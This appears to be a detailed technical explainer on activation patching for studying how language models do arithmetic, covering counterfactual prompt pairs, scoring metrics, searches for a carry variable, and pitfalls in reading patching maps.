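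Word problems usually have no single token that can be swapped to change the operation. Qu and Gomes took problems that needed one more step than a simpler version, and padded the simpler version to the same length with a clause that required no calculation. They then ran the longer problem through Llama 3.3 70B, replacing the residual stream across the whole question with that of the padded version. The normalised effect was 1.00 before layer 22 and had fallen to 0.21 by layer 36, which suggests that information about the operations had already moved to later positions by then. When the two problems differed only in their numbers, the same patch still had an effect of 0.62 at layer 39, which dropped to 0.26 at layer 40. The model therefore seems to determine which operations to perform before it uses the numbers.

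That comparison is fairly persuasive because only the pairs changed. But an extra step normally adds an extra number, so the first set of pairs probably didn't fully isolate the operation. In another test, Qu and Gomes gave both problems the same written solution, which left out the extra step, and patched its last token. They measured whether the model went on to announce an answer, so the size of the answer didn't directly affect the score. The effect rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36.

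### Changing the whole prompt

Nikankin and colleagues used random pairs of prompts, such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", which differ in both operands, the operator and the answer. Such pairs suit a first search because patching between them can reveal almost any component involved in the particular calculation. But they give little indication of what information a component carries. Mueller and colleagues argue that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task under study, and a random prompt defines it very loosely.

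Recording more logits would help show what a patched activation carries. If the model processes "226 − 68 =" and receives an activation from "21 + 17 =" that carries only the plus sign, it should answer 294. If the activation carries only 17, the answer should be 209, and if it carries the result of the addition, the answer should be 38. (Carrying only 21 would give −47, which isn't a single token.) Nikankin and colleagues scored only the two prompts' correct answers, 158 and 38, and used other evidence to work out what the components did. They found, for instance, that one important attention head attends mainly to the operator, while two others each attend to one of the operands.

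They also made separate maps for the four operators and compared the 3,200 most important neurons from each. They report that about 45% of each operator's neurons are unique to it, which seems too high given their average overlap of 54%. They calculate overlap by dividing the number of neurons that two lists share by the number of distinct neurons in the two lists combined. An overlap of 54% therefore means that two lists share roughly 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each list, so on average no more than about 30% can be unique to one operator. The maps don't show whether the shared neurons handle operands, the size of the answer or something else.

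### Removing the operation

Zhang and colleagues removed the operation instead of replacing plus with minus. They changed "42 plus 34 is equal to" to "42 nothing 34 is equal to" and "3 + 5 =" to "3 < 5 =". They wanted to keep the grammar and the numbers but remove the reason to calculate, so that a difference between the runs would reflect the calculation and not the form of the sentence.

A head that copied 42 to the last position regardless of context should be dark on such a map, because 42 is in both prompts. But several of the heads that Zhang and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B, including head 22 in layer 12, attend mainly to operands. Most likely, these heads copy the numbers mainly when the sentence requires a calculation. An operand swap can't reveal this, because both of its prompts require a calculation. The heads could also be copying the second operand in a different form, since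 its vector can reflect the word before it.

The prompt "42 nothing 34 is equal to" has no correct answer, so r' is undefined. That rules out the logit difference, its normalised version, the ratio metric and the log ratio of whole answers. The change in ln P(r) and the KL divergence can still be used. Zhang and colleagues used the relative change in the logit of the right answer, which doesn't need r' but depends on the arbitrary zero point of the logit scale. An experimenter could also choose another answer to replace r'. On "47 nothing 35 =", for example, the logit of 82 minus the logit of 12 would show how strongly a patch favours adding over subtracting.

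Without a rival number for comparison, the score no longer cancels out a boost to all numbers. This matters more than usual here because a strange sentence may make the model less likely to predict a number at all.

Replacing the operator may not completely remove the calculation either. After "3 + 5 =", LLaMA2-7B gave 8 a probability of 53%. After "3 < 5 =", its most likely output was 2, the difference between the two numbers, with a probability of 25%. This is only one example, but "<" may have changed the operation instead of removing it. The other example has a more definite flaw, because the counterfactual still contained part of the right answer. LLaMA2 writes numbers digit by digit, so Zhang and colleagues supplied the first digit of 76 and had the model predict the second. Their counterfactual was "42 nothing 34 is equal to 7", and the correct digit, 6, was the model's second most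 likely output.

Odd wording could also disturb the model in ways unrelated to arithmetic. The inserted activations come from a real prompt, but one the model would rarely encounter. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the particular replacement doesn't matter much. For powers, they replaced the symbol with "<" in one template and "power" with "none" in another, and both prompt pairs led to the same five heads. Disabling those heads lowered accuracy by 66% and 62%. However, both replacements are unnatural, so this result doesn't rule out a disturbance common to both.

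Their test on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, used more fluent text. They replaced "Calculate the number of gigabytes still available" with "Describe the location of gigabytes still available". Six of the ten strongest heads were the same as before. Disabling only the other four, which attended mainly to words, reduced accuracy by 26% on GSM8K and by 2% on the simple sums. Some of these four may help the model process the story. But the replacement also removes the request for a number, so this prompt pair could pick out heads that detect what kind of answer is required.

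A retrieval question would avoid most of these problems. For the story "Ann has 47 apples and 35 pens," the original question could be "How many items does Ann have?" and the counterfactual "How many pens does Ann have?" Both are ordinary English and ask for a number, but only the first requires addition. The counterfactual also has a correct answer, 35, so the logit difference works again.

### Removing or altering a worked example

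Models often do better at arithmetic with few-shot prompting, in which one or more solved problems come before the question, than with zero-shot prompting, in which the model sees only the question. In *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) used patching to study what the example contributes. Their problems had three operands, as in "1 + 3 + 4 = 8. 6 + 6 + 3 =". One example raised Pythia-12B's accuracy from 28.3% to 52.1%, and further examples did not raise it further.

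They kept only the problems that the model got right with the example and wrong without it. They ran each problem without the example and inserted activations from the run with it. The score was the change in the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the logit of the wrong answer the model had given without the example. To align the tokens, they filled the example's place in the shorter prompt with blanks, followed by the beginning-of-text token.

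In Pythia-12B, residual-stream patches were most effective at the example's answer in the early layers, and later at the final "=". Among single components, the first-layer MLP at the example's answer stood out. Polyakov and colleagues then altered the example:

| Example before the question | Accuracy | Effect of the first-layer MLP at the example's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 | 100% (by selection) | 3.16 |
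| 1 + 3 + 4 = 15 | 37.4% | 2.53 |
| 1 + 3 + 4 = eight | 30.6% | 1.53 |
| 1 + 3 + 4 = fifteen | 29.2% | 1.38 |
| 1 + 3 + 4 = x | 0% | 0.71 |

When they replaced the operands with unrelated symbols and left the answer unchanged, accuracy was 69.4%. They conclude that a consistent format matters more than correct arithmetic. The patching effects support this conclusion better than the accuracies do, because a wrong result lowered accuracy by 63 percentage points and a changed format by only 7 more. The model also often answered in the wrong format after a format change, so some of its errors may have been correct sums written as words.

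The selection makes all of these falls hard to interpret. The model got every problem in the sample right with that particular example, so it would probably score below 100% even with a different correct example. The accuracies of 28.3% and 52.1% imply that an example rescued between 33% and 73% of the problems that the model failed without one. If the rescues were mostly luck, the model would score somewhere in that range with a fresh correct example, and the 37.4% for a wrong result might be hardly any worse. Some problems are presumably easier to rescue than others, so the score with a fresh correct example should be higher, but only a test would show by how much. The 0% in the last row is easier to interpret. It means that an example ending in "x" was no better than no example, since the model got all these problems wrong without one.

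The score compares the correct answer with the wrong answer that the model originally preferred, so general damage to the model can again look like a positive effect. This may have happened in the last row, where patching from the prompt with an example ending in "x" had an effect of 0.71, even though the model never answered correctly after that example. Some of the 3.16 may therefore also come from damage rather than from useful information in the example.

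Polyakov and colleagues chose their padding because the model solved more problems with it than with the alternatives, so padding can itself affect accuracy. A patch might therefore offset a loss of accuracy caused by the blanks as well as supply what the example would have provided. Sun also used blanks, padding each question to the combined length of the question and the model's own response. Qu and Gomes used neutral clauses, which are less likely than blanks to disrupt a model but may add content of their own.

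A further experiment better supports the role of format. Polyakov and colleagues averaged the attention heads' outputs at the last token over many prompts with examples, combined those from the most helpful heads into one vector, and added it to prompts without examples. Pythia-12B's accuracy on numerals rose from 48.6% to 64.3%, the same as with a real example. The average covered several operations, so the vector probably did not indicate which one to perform. This test also included problems that the model could already solve. However, Pythia-12B's gain was only about 11 problems out of 70, and in Llama 3.1 8B the vector raised accuracy from 30.0% to 55.0%, well short of the 76.7% with a real example.

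*Function Induction and Task Generalization* keeps the same examples in both prompts and changes only their answers, so the prompts have equal lengths and need no padding. One prompt contains true sums, such as "1 + 1 = 2", while in the other every answer is one too high, as in "1 + 1 = 3". Both end with the same question, "3 + 3 =", so r is 7 for the shifted prompt and r' is 6. Because the two answers always differ by one, this design largely avoids confusing a change of operation with a change in the size of the answer, which is a problem when plus is swapped for minus. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing the outputs of six attention heads with those from the ordinary prompt reduced accuracy on the shifted task from 86% to 0%, and the model then gave the true sum every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference. However, the search that identified the six heads used only four examples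 per prompt, and with four examples the model got only 33% of the shifted sums right.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses another helpful control, which takes the activations from a prompt with the same rule and number of examples but different tokens. Any benefit that remains can't depend on the particular tokens. For arithmetic, an experimenter could patch from "2 + 5 + 6 = 13" as well as from "1 + 3 + 4 = 8" to check whether the patch carries information about the example's numbers.

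### Whether to include examples at all

Nikankin and colleagues left out worked examples so that their map would contain only components directly linked to arithmetic. Yan also omitted them, prompting with only "Calculate:" and the problem. Omitting examples is safer if the model can add without them. Examples can also introduce shortcuts, since the model may copy a number from an earlier answer. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* guards against this in its accuracy tests by excluding the right answer from the examples' answers.

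Worked examples distort a patching map less if both prompts contain the same ones. Components that process only the examples then behave much the same in both runs, so patching them has little effect. The examples can still affect a circuit test that replaces components' activations with averages, because the averages may not preserve the information the model took from a particular set of examples.

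Leaving examples out also reduces the number of usable problems with weaker models. MPT-7B, another model that Polyakov and colleagues tested, solved 6% of their problems without an example and 43% with one. A zero-shot study that kept only correctly answered problems would discard 94% of them, and the rest would probably be unusually easy.

### Choosing a pair

The table lists the main kinds of counterfactual for "47 + 35 =", including the operand changes.

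| Counterfactual | r' | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operand: 41 + 35 | 76 | Where does information about 47 go? | At "=", the operand and the sum look alike |
| Both operands: 21 + 58 | 79 | Which components depend on the numbers? | Operands, total, digits and carry all change |
| Same result: 29 + 53 | 82 | Which components carry operands and not just the sum? | The usual logit difference is always zero |
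| Operator: 47 − 35 | 12 | Where does the model represent the operation? | The result and its size also change |
| Whole prompt: 96 − 17 | 79 | Which components take part at all? | The pair doesn't show what they carry |
| Operation removed: 47 nothing 35 | None | What happens only when there is something to calculate? | Odd text, and no rival answer |
| Worked example removed | The model's earlier wrong answer | What does having an example contribute? | Padding and the selection of rescued problems |
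| Examples' answers raised by one | 83 | How do examples change the operation? | The model must first learn the new rule |

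## Prompt pairs that isolate a carry or a digit

If a language model adds column by column, carrying 1 when a column sums to 10 or more, it must represent the carry somewhere, and a suitable pair of prompts can help find it. For example, the original prompt could be "47 + 35 =" and the counterfactual "41 + 31 =". The operands have the same tens digits in both prompts, and both answers end in 2. The answers, 82 and 72, differ only because 7 + 5 produces a carry and 1 + 1 doesn't.

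The operands' ones digits unavoidably still differ. For the carry to change while the answer's last digit stays the same, the sums of the ones digits must differ by 10. A single digit can change by at most 9, so both ones digits have to change. Patching a component that only copies the 7 or the 5 can therefore have an effect too. The counterfactual "46 + 36 =" helps to identify such components because it changes the ones digits but keeps the original carry and sum.

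The answer's tens digit also changes whenever the carry does. The counterfactual "37 + 35 =" separates the two, because both prompts now have a carry but the counterfactual's answer is again 72. Patching a component that holds only the carry should therefore have no effect, while patching one that holds the answer's tens digit should have as much effect as before.

### Predicting a new answer

A stricter test is to predict the exact answer the model should give after patching. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with "17 + 25 =" as the original prompt (r = 42) and "30 + 47 =" as the counterfactual (r' = 77). Only the original has a carry. If the patch removes that carry and changes nothing else, the model should answer 32.

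The table compares this pair with two others.

| What the patch carries | From 47 + 35 into 41 + 31 | From 47 + 35 into 51 + 31 | From 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 | 82 | 42 |
| Only the carry | 82 | 92 | 32 |
| Both ones digits | 82 | 92 | 37 |
| The answer's tens digit | 82 | 82 | 72 |
| The whole sum | 82 | 82 | 77 |

With 41 + 31, every kind of information gives 82. With 51 + 31, the two sums are equal, so an answer of 92 can't come from copying the answer or part of it. Only the last pair gives a different answer in every row. As in Merin's two-step problems, an answer that is correct for neither prompt, here 32, is unlikely to come from general damage.

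The logit difference between r and r' doesn't measure changes in the logit of a third answer. Suppose the logits are 17 for r = 42, 9 for r' = 77 and 12 for 32, and the patch raises the logit of 32 to 19 without changing the other two. The model now outputs 32, as predicted, but the logit difference is still 8.

Researchers therefore score these experiments by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched model gives the answer that a proposed algorithm predicts. For the carry, let c be 1 if the original sum has a carry out of the units column and 0 if it doesn't, and let c' be the same for the counterfactual. Over N pairs,

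$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{patched answer}_i = r_i + 10\,(c'_i - c_i)\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 when the two sides match and 0 otherwise. For 17 + 25, the prediction is 42 + 10(0 − 1) = 32. When both sums have the same carry, the formula predicts no change, so a patch can also fail by altering an answer that it should have left alone.

### The seven counterfactuals in MIB

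MIB supplies seven counterfactuals for each sum. These are its examples for 27 + 64, with the carries worked out for each.

| Intended change | Counterfactual | Answer | Carry out of units | Carry out of tens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original) | 27 + 64 | 91 | 1 | 0 |
| Random operands | 42 + 29 | 71 | 1 | 0 |
| Ones digit of the first operand | 24 + 64 | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| Ones digit of the second operand | 27 + 61 | 88 | 0 | 0 |
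| Tens digit of the first operand | 47 + 64 | 111 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit of the second operand | 27 + 44 | 71 | 1 | 0 |
| Carry out of the units column | 21 + 60 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry out of the tens column | 77 + 64 | 141 | 1 | 1 |

Changing 27 to 24 also removes the carry, so this example doesn't isolate the digit. Changing 27 to 28 would isolate it, since 8 + 4 still carries. The last example adds a carry into the hundreds but also changes the answer's tens digit from 9 to 4. Using 97 + 94 = 191 would keep that digit at 9, but both operands' tens digits would have to change.

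### Distributed alignment search

Patching a whole residual-stream vector usually moves the operands or the sum along with any carry. The carry might occupy only a small part of the vector, and that part needn't line up with individual neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for it by training:

1. The experimenter chooses a layer, a token position and a quantity in the proposed algorithm, here the carry.
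2. The search starts from k random directions at right angles to one another. Mueller and colleagues used 16 for the carry, in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions.
3. For each prompt pair, the experimenter replaces the original vector's component along those directions with the counterfactual's, and lets the model finish its answer.
4. Training adjusts the directions to make the predicted answer more likely. The model itself doesn't change.
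5. The experimenter measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the replacement in step 3 as

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

where h with subscript o is the original's vector, h with subscript c is the counterfactual's, and the columns of R are the k directions. If k equals the full dimension of the vector, this is an ordinary residual-stream patch.

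### The carry results

Mueller and colleagues trained on about 30,000 examples and tried two positions, the last token and the end of the second operand. Half of their pairs had random operands. The other half were matched in the same way as 47 + 35 and 41 + 31, for example 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. They compared DAS with simpler ways of choosing what to swap, including features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks a vector into a small number of active features. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

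| What the patch swaps | Llama 3.1 8B, mean over layers | Llama 3.1 8B, best layer | Gemma 2 2B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 54 | 65 | 35 |
| Selected dimensions of the vector | 47 | 58 | 43 |
| Selected principal components | 37 | 56 | 44 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 38 | 55 | 44 |
| The whole vector | 35 | 45 | 35 |

The best score, 65%, is only about 15 points higher than a patch would get by copying the counterfactual's entire answer. Such a patch would be right on every matched pair and almost never right on a random one, for an average of about 50%. A patch that did nothing would average about 25%, because it would be wrong on every matched pair and right on about half of the random pairs, those in which both sums have the same carry. A method could also reach 65% by getting 90% of the matched pairs and 40% of the random ones right, which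 is worse on the random pairs than doing nothing.

Mueller and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happened. On matched pairs, DAS seemed to find the carry at the last token in the middle layers. On random pairs, they report "a total failure". They think DAS had probably found the answer's tens digit, which changes with the carry in every matched pair. They conclude that the model may have no separate carry, or may store one in a form that DAS can't isolate.

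### More flexible maps

DAS can only select directions. If a model stores the carry in a more complicated way, a search might need a non-linear function to extract it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition based on MIB, in which one team submitted two non-linear extensions of DAS. One passes the selected features through a function that squashes large values. On the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 53% on average and 65% at its best layer, no better than DAS. The other, which adds a small neural network during training, has no arithmetic score. The significant gains that the paper describes across tasks occurred on other tasks, such as identifying a city's continent, where the average rose from 75% to 84%, but not on the carry.

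A higher score wouldn't have settled the question either, because a flexible enough map can find a variable that the model doesn't use. Training searches for any intervention that produces the right answers, and the map itself may perform the missing computation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows this on a task about whether pairs of objects match. With linear maps, the scores depended on the layer, as they should if a variable exists only in some layers, but with non-linear maps they no longer did.

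Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can cause the same trouble, and one of their two main examples is the carry. When DAS uses a single direction, it reads from the counterfactual and writes to the original along that same direction. A general linear map can read along one direction, u, and write along another, v:

$$h = h_o + v\,(u \cdot h_c - u \cdot h_o), \qquad u \cdot v = 1$$

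Suppose that u mostly distinguishes sums that carry from sums that don't, and v mostly moves the answer up or down by 10. The bracket is then large when the two carries differ, so the answer changes by 10, and close to zero when they match, so the answer stays the same. The patch has exactly the effect a carry would have, even if the model never uses the information along u to choose the tens digit.

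Sutter and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with a map only slightly more flexible than DAS. The map rotates the vector and then applies a general linear map to two coordinates. It controlled the carry better than rotation alone. But when they moved the model's activations within the resulting plane, they found that one direction separated the sums by carry, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. In a similar analysis of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, which the model does use to choose the verb, the two directions lined up.

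They then removed the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy on two-digit addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% when they removed random planes instead. If the model had depended on this plane for its carries, roughly half of the sums should have failed. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, so this isn't conclusive. Stronger evidence is that the same carry information could also be linked to changes in the answer other than 10. No method of column addition has a carry worth some other amount, so the link must have come from the map. Sutter and colleagues also prove that rotations can create false variables of this kind, though under stricter conditions, so ordinary DAS can have the same problem.

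### Swapping the neurons for one digit

*Modular Arithmetic* tested whether models compute the ones, tens and hundreds digits separately, using existing neurons instead of a trained map. The researchers first ran 1,000 three-digit additions and 1,000 subtractions, all without carries, and gave each MLP neuron a Fisher score for each digit position. The score is high if a neuron's activation is similar whenever that column contains the same sub-problem, such as 7 + 1, and different when the sub-problem differs. Neurons that scored above a threshold formed the group for that digit.

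The researchers then swapped one group of neurons at a time at the last token. In Llama 3 8B, the swap covered the MLPs from layer 15 or 16 to layer 24. Each test set had 200 pairs of prompts that shared one operand and differed in every digit of the other. For example, 123 + 456 is 579 and 123 + 562 is 685. Inserting the ones-digit neurons from the second sum into the first should give 575, the tens-digit neurons should give 589, and the hundreds-digit neurons should give 679. The table shows how often the model switched to the predicted answer.

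| Model | Addition: ones | Tens | Hundreds | Subtraction: ones | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

Random damage would very rarely produce these particular numbers, so the groups carry information about individual digits, but they don't separate the digits cleanly. When the researchers swapped the ones-digit group in Llama 3 8B, the original answer's probability fell by 79 percentage points. The predicted answer gained 31 points, and the answer with the tens digit also swapped gained 11. About 30 points went to numbers that didn't combine the digits of the two sums. The groups are also large. On average, about 60% of a layer's MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B belonged to a group for addition. The success rates are for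 the best of seven thresholds in each case, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

Gemma 2 9B, which has to produce only the hundreds digit at "=", was an exception. The researchers found a hundreds group with 70% to 90% of the neurons, a tens group that was large only in layers 28 to 31, and no group for the ones digit. Swapping the hundreds group changed the first digit almost every time, which is unsurprising because the patch replaces most of each layer. The researchers suggest that the tens group might help the model anticipate a carry into the hundreds.

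Behavioural tests support that suggestion. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that Mistral and Gemma models usually get the hundreds digit right when the tens digits alone determine the carry, and often get it wrong otherwise. In 347 + 255, for example, the tens digits add up to 9, so the ones digits determine whether the answer begins with 5 or 6.

*Modular Arithmetic* also reports an experiment on Llama 3 8B that swaps digit groups when the inserted digit should bring a carry. The experiment inserts the ones-digit neurons from 347 + 415 = 762 into a run of 347 + 231 = 578. The new ones column is 7 + 5, so a model that worked out the carry from the swapped neurons would answer 582. The probability of 572, which has the new digit but no carry, rose much more than that of 582. Carries from the tens to the hundreds gave the same pattern.

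The researchers infer that the model probably handles carries in separate mechanisms. That is possible, but the result is hard to interpret because they chose the neurons using only sums without carries. A neuron that responds specifically to a carry would have had little chance of scoring high. The missing carry could be in neurons they never swapped, or the model might not compute carries as a separate step.

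### Whether there is a separate carry

Some models have an internal carry that patching can change. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes two-layer models trained on addition in which separate parts add the digits, check whether each total exceeds 9, work out where a carry is needed and add it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports swapping carries of 5 and 10 in a small model trained on multiplication. Replacing one vector after the fifth block produced the answer for the other carry in 84% of cases. The test can therefore succeed when a suitable variable exists. But the models in both papers were small and specially trained, so we can't infer from them what a general language model does.

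A general model may contain information about the carry that is hard to control. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations, could recover carries from Olmo-3-7B at every layer. But pushing the activations along the probes' directions didn't change the carry correctly. DAS produced the complete predicted answer on one of 64 test pairs (1.6%) in an early version of the model and eight (12.5%) in the final version. A probe can succeed even if the model never computes a carry, because the operands' ones digits are enough to determine it.

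DAS does find other quantities in arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues used it at the last token in Llama 3.1 8B to swap, almost perfectly, the operands just before the layer 18 MLP and the sum just after it. They used at most 16 directions, the number that Mueller and colleagues used for the carry in the same model. So the failure to isolate a carry in this model probably doesn't mean that DAS is too weak for addition.

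Feucht and colleagues also describe a way of adding that wouldn't need a carry. They found that the model represents sums partly as positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and that 28 neurons in layer 18 help compute these positions. On the circle with period 100, 47 is at 169.2° and 35 is at 126°. Adding the angles gives 295.2°, the position of 82, without moving a 1 from the ones column to the tens. On the circle with period 10, the same operation gives the last digit, 2.

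When Feucht and colleagues changed these circular features, the model's answers moved towards the new sum, but they had to make the features ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that other information contributes too. MIB's negative result comes from testing one vector at a time at two token positions, so it could have missed a carry spread over several places. On present evidence, Llama 3.1 8B is more likely to compute the sum more directly than to use a separate carry. A pair such as 47 + 35 and 51 + 31 would help test this, because both sums are 82 but only the first needs a carry. Patching the carry alone from the first prompt into the second should change the answer to 92, while patching the sum should leave it at 82.

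## Reading a map of components and token positions

A single bright cell in a patching map supports a much narrower claim than the claim that the corresponding part of the model does the addition.

### What one cell measures

In the earlier example, inserting one MLP's output from "47 + 35 =" into "21 + 58 =" moved the logit difference by 5 out of a possible 12. This is a measured causal effect, because the model ran both with and without the patch. With everything else coming from "21 + 58 =", this one vector moves the model five twelfths of the way towards 82.

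The vector may carry something that earlier layers worked out, so this result doesn't show that the MLP itself worked out 82. It also doesn't show that the metric would fall by 5 without this MLP, or that the MLP accounts for five twelfths of the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results apply only to the kind of prompt the experimenter used, so a map made from two-digit sums is not evidence about word problems.

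Averaging over prompt pairs also hides how much the effect varies between them. An average effect of 0.1 in a cell could mean that the component contributes a little to every sum, or that it is decisive for a tenth of the sums and irrelevant to the rest. Plotting the effect for each pair distinguishes the two cases without any extra runs.

### Cells with a predictable value

Some cells must be zero because of how the experiment is designed. In the prompts "47 + 35 =" and "47 + 38 =", 47 and the plus sign come before the first difference. Attention copies information only forwards, so the activations at those positions are identical in both runs, and patching them must have no effect in any layer. Patching the last layer anywhere except "=" must also have no effect. A clearly non-zero value in any of these cells means the code has a bug.

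Early-layer cells at the changed tokens are high almost by construction, because the two runs initially differ only there. Zhang and Nanda set aside the large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL because the first MLP strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task.

Patching the residual stream at every position at once, after any layer, replaces the whole state of the computation. The patched run then matches the run the activations came from, so every layer gets a perfect score. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) avoids this by patching only the last token before the model's choice.

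### Why the cells don't add up

Information about 47 might pass through the first MLP at the 47 token, then through an attention head, then through a late MLP at the "=" token. If each is the only route at its stage, patching any one of them could produce the full effect of changing 47. Adding the effects in their three cells of the map would count the same information three times.

The table shows how misleading a sum can be. A and B are two components, and 1 means the patch has its full effect, either restoring or destroying the answer.

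| Arrangement | Direction | A alone | B alone | Sum of the cells | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feeds B | Either | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Either one is sufficient | Disrupting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either one is sufficient | Restoring | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | Disrupting | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | Restoring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The joint effect is 1 in every row, but the cells add up to either 0 or 2. The last four rows are the OR and AND gates described earlier. The two gates give opposite results in each direction, so an experimenter can often tell them apart by mapping both directions. However, a chain and an AND gate look the same in the disrupting direction.

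Patching pairs of components would be more conclusive, but there are too many pairs to try them all. On a four-token prompt, Llama 3 8B has 4,096 attention-head cells, which form more than 8 million pairs. In practice, researchers test a few pairs or groups that they already suspect.

Full restoration also doesn't show that the patched components are the whole circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such a set of components as a cross-section of the circuit. All the relevant information passes through it, but other necessary components can lie before or after it.

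### Backup components and self-repair

Redundancy in real models is usually partial. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), the source of the 70% figure for backup heads, reports that when one attention layer is disabled, another often compensates. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups. The paper also reports that late MLPs tend to suppress the most likely token. If a patch makes 82 less likely, a late MLP may suppress it less, which hides part of the patch's effect.

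*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this for individual attention heads. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the answer's logit through the residual stream, without going through later components. If patching the head changes its direct effect by ΔDE and the final logit by Δz, then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta z - \Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit of 82. If a patch removes all of that contribution but the logit falls by only 1.2, self-repair has made up the other 2.8, and the map shows less than a third of what the head normally contributes.

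In Pythia-1B, tested on a million tokens of ordinary text, many heads in the later layers showed imperfect self-repair. Even heads in the last layer did, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. The compensation for these heads must therefore come from the final normalisation rather than from a backup component. If a patch shrinks the residual stream, the normalisation scales up what is left.

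Whole sequences of layers can be redundant too. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They passed the name through only some of the layers and gave the skipped layers activations from a different name. In Llama, about six steps, counting the initial embedding, were enough on average, and the process ended around layer 5. But for 80% of the facts, another set of layers also worked, typically a longer one ending around layer 14. In Qwen, they found another working set for 83% of the facts.

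Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the models ever use the alternative layers without intervention. The depth of these layers also depended on the patching method. The average endpoint in Llama moved from layer 14 to layer 18 when the skipped layers received the name's latest state instead of another name's activations. The experiments used facts rather than arithmetic, but the results are a good reason to doubt any claim that a model must do something in one particular layer just because patching that layer works.

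### Patching several layers at once

If an effect is spread over neighbouring layers, an experimenter can patch a window of them together and slide the window up the model. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer separately and adding the effects. They used GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, adding noise to the subject's name, and scored by probability. The peak from window patching was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Across other metrics and types of counterfactual, windows typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than summing did.

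Two things could explain why patching a window of layers has a different effect from patching single layers. Patching the whole window stops the counterfactual's information from re-entering between the patched layers, which a single patch can't do. The layers may also do something important together that none of them can do alone.

Measuring effects in probability likely adds to the gap. Suppose the right answer starts at a probability of 1%, and each of five layers multiplies its odds by 2.7, which raises its logit by 1. Patching one layer raises the probability by 1.7 percentage points, so the five separate effects add up to 8 points. Patching all five together raises it by 59 points, even though the layers don't interact. With the logit difference, the sum and the joint effect would both be 5. This can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang and Nanda also found gaps with the logit difference,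 but it makes the ratios of 1.40 to 1.75 an unreliable measure of how much the layers interact.

Some experiments use much larger windows. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026), a study of number sequences, patches a layer and every layer above it, so that later layers can't suppress a short-lived signal. This makes weak effects easier to detect, but a high value at layer 10 then reflects the joint effect of patching layers 10 to 32. The change from one starting layer to the next is more informative. If the effect is high when the patch starts at layer 10 and low when it starts at layer 11, the high effect depended on patching layer 10.

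Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small. The result should then be reported as the effect of the window, not of the layer at its centre.

### The map of Llama 3 8B

Nikankin and colleagues mapped Llama 3 8B in the disrupting direction. They used the random prompt pairs described earlier and replaced one MLP layer or attention head at a single position each time.

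The first MLP had a large effect at the operands and the operator, as expected, since those tokens differ between random prompts. At "=", the middle and late MLPs had strong effects. Very few attention heads mattered, and each copied information from a single earlier position to "=". The overall pattern resembles the one Stolfo and colleagues found in GPT-J.

The map comes from patching in the disrupting direction, so a head with a dark cell could still have a backup. Nikankin and colleagues partly addressed this in their next test. They selected a circuit from the map and replaced everything outside it at once, including any backups. They used the formula given earlier to calculate the circuit's faithfulness on a new set of 100 prompts per operator. This test produced the average faithfulness of 0.96.

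The map used replacement activations from one other prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", whereas the faithfulness test used each component's average activation at that position over all the arithmetic prompts. Averaging removes what distinguishes one sum from another but keeps what the sums have in common. If a head outside the circuit always signals that a number comes next, its average activation still does so. The faithfulness score of 0.96 therefore describes how the circuit performs when the components outside it still carry information common to all the arithmetic prompts.

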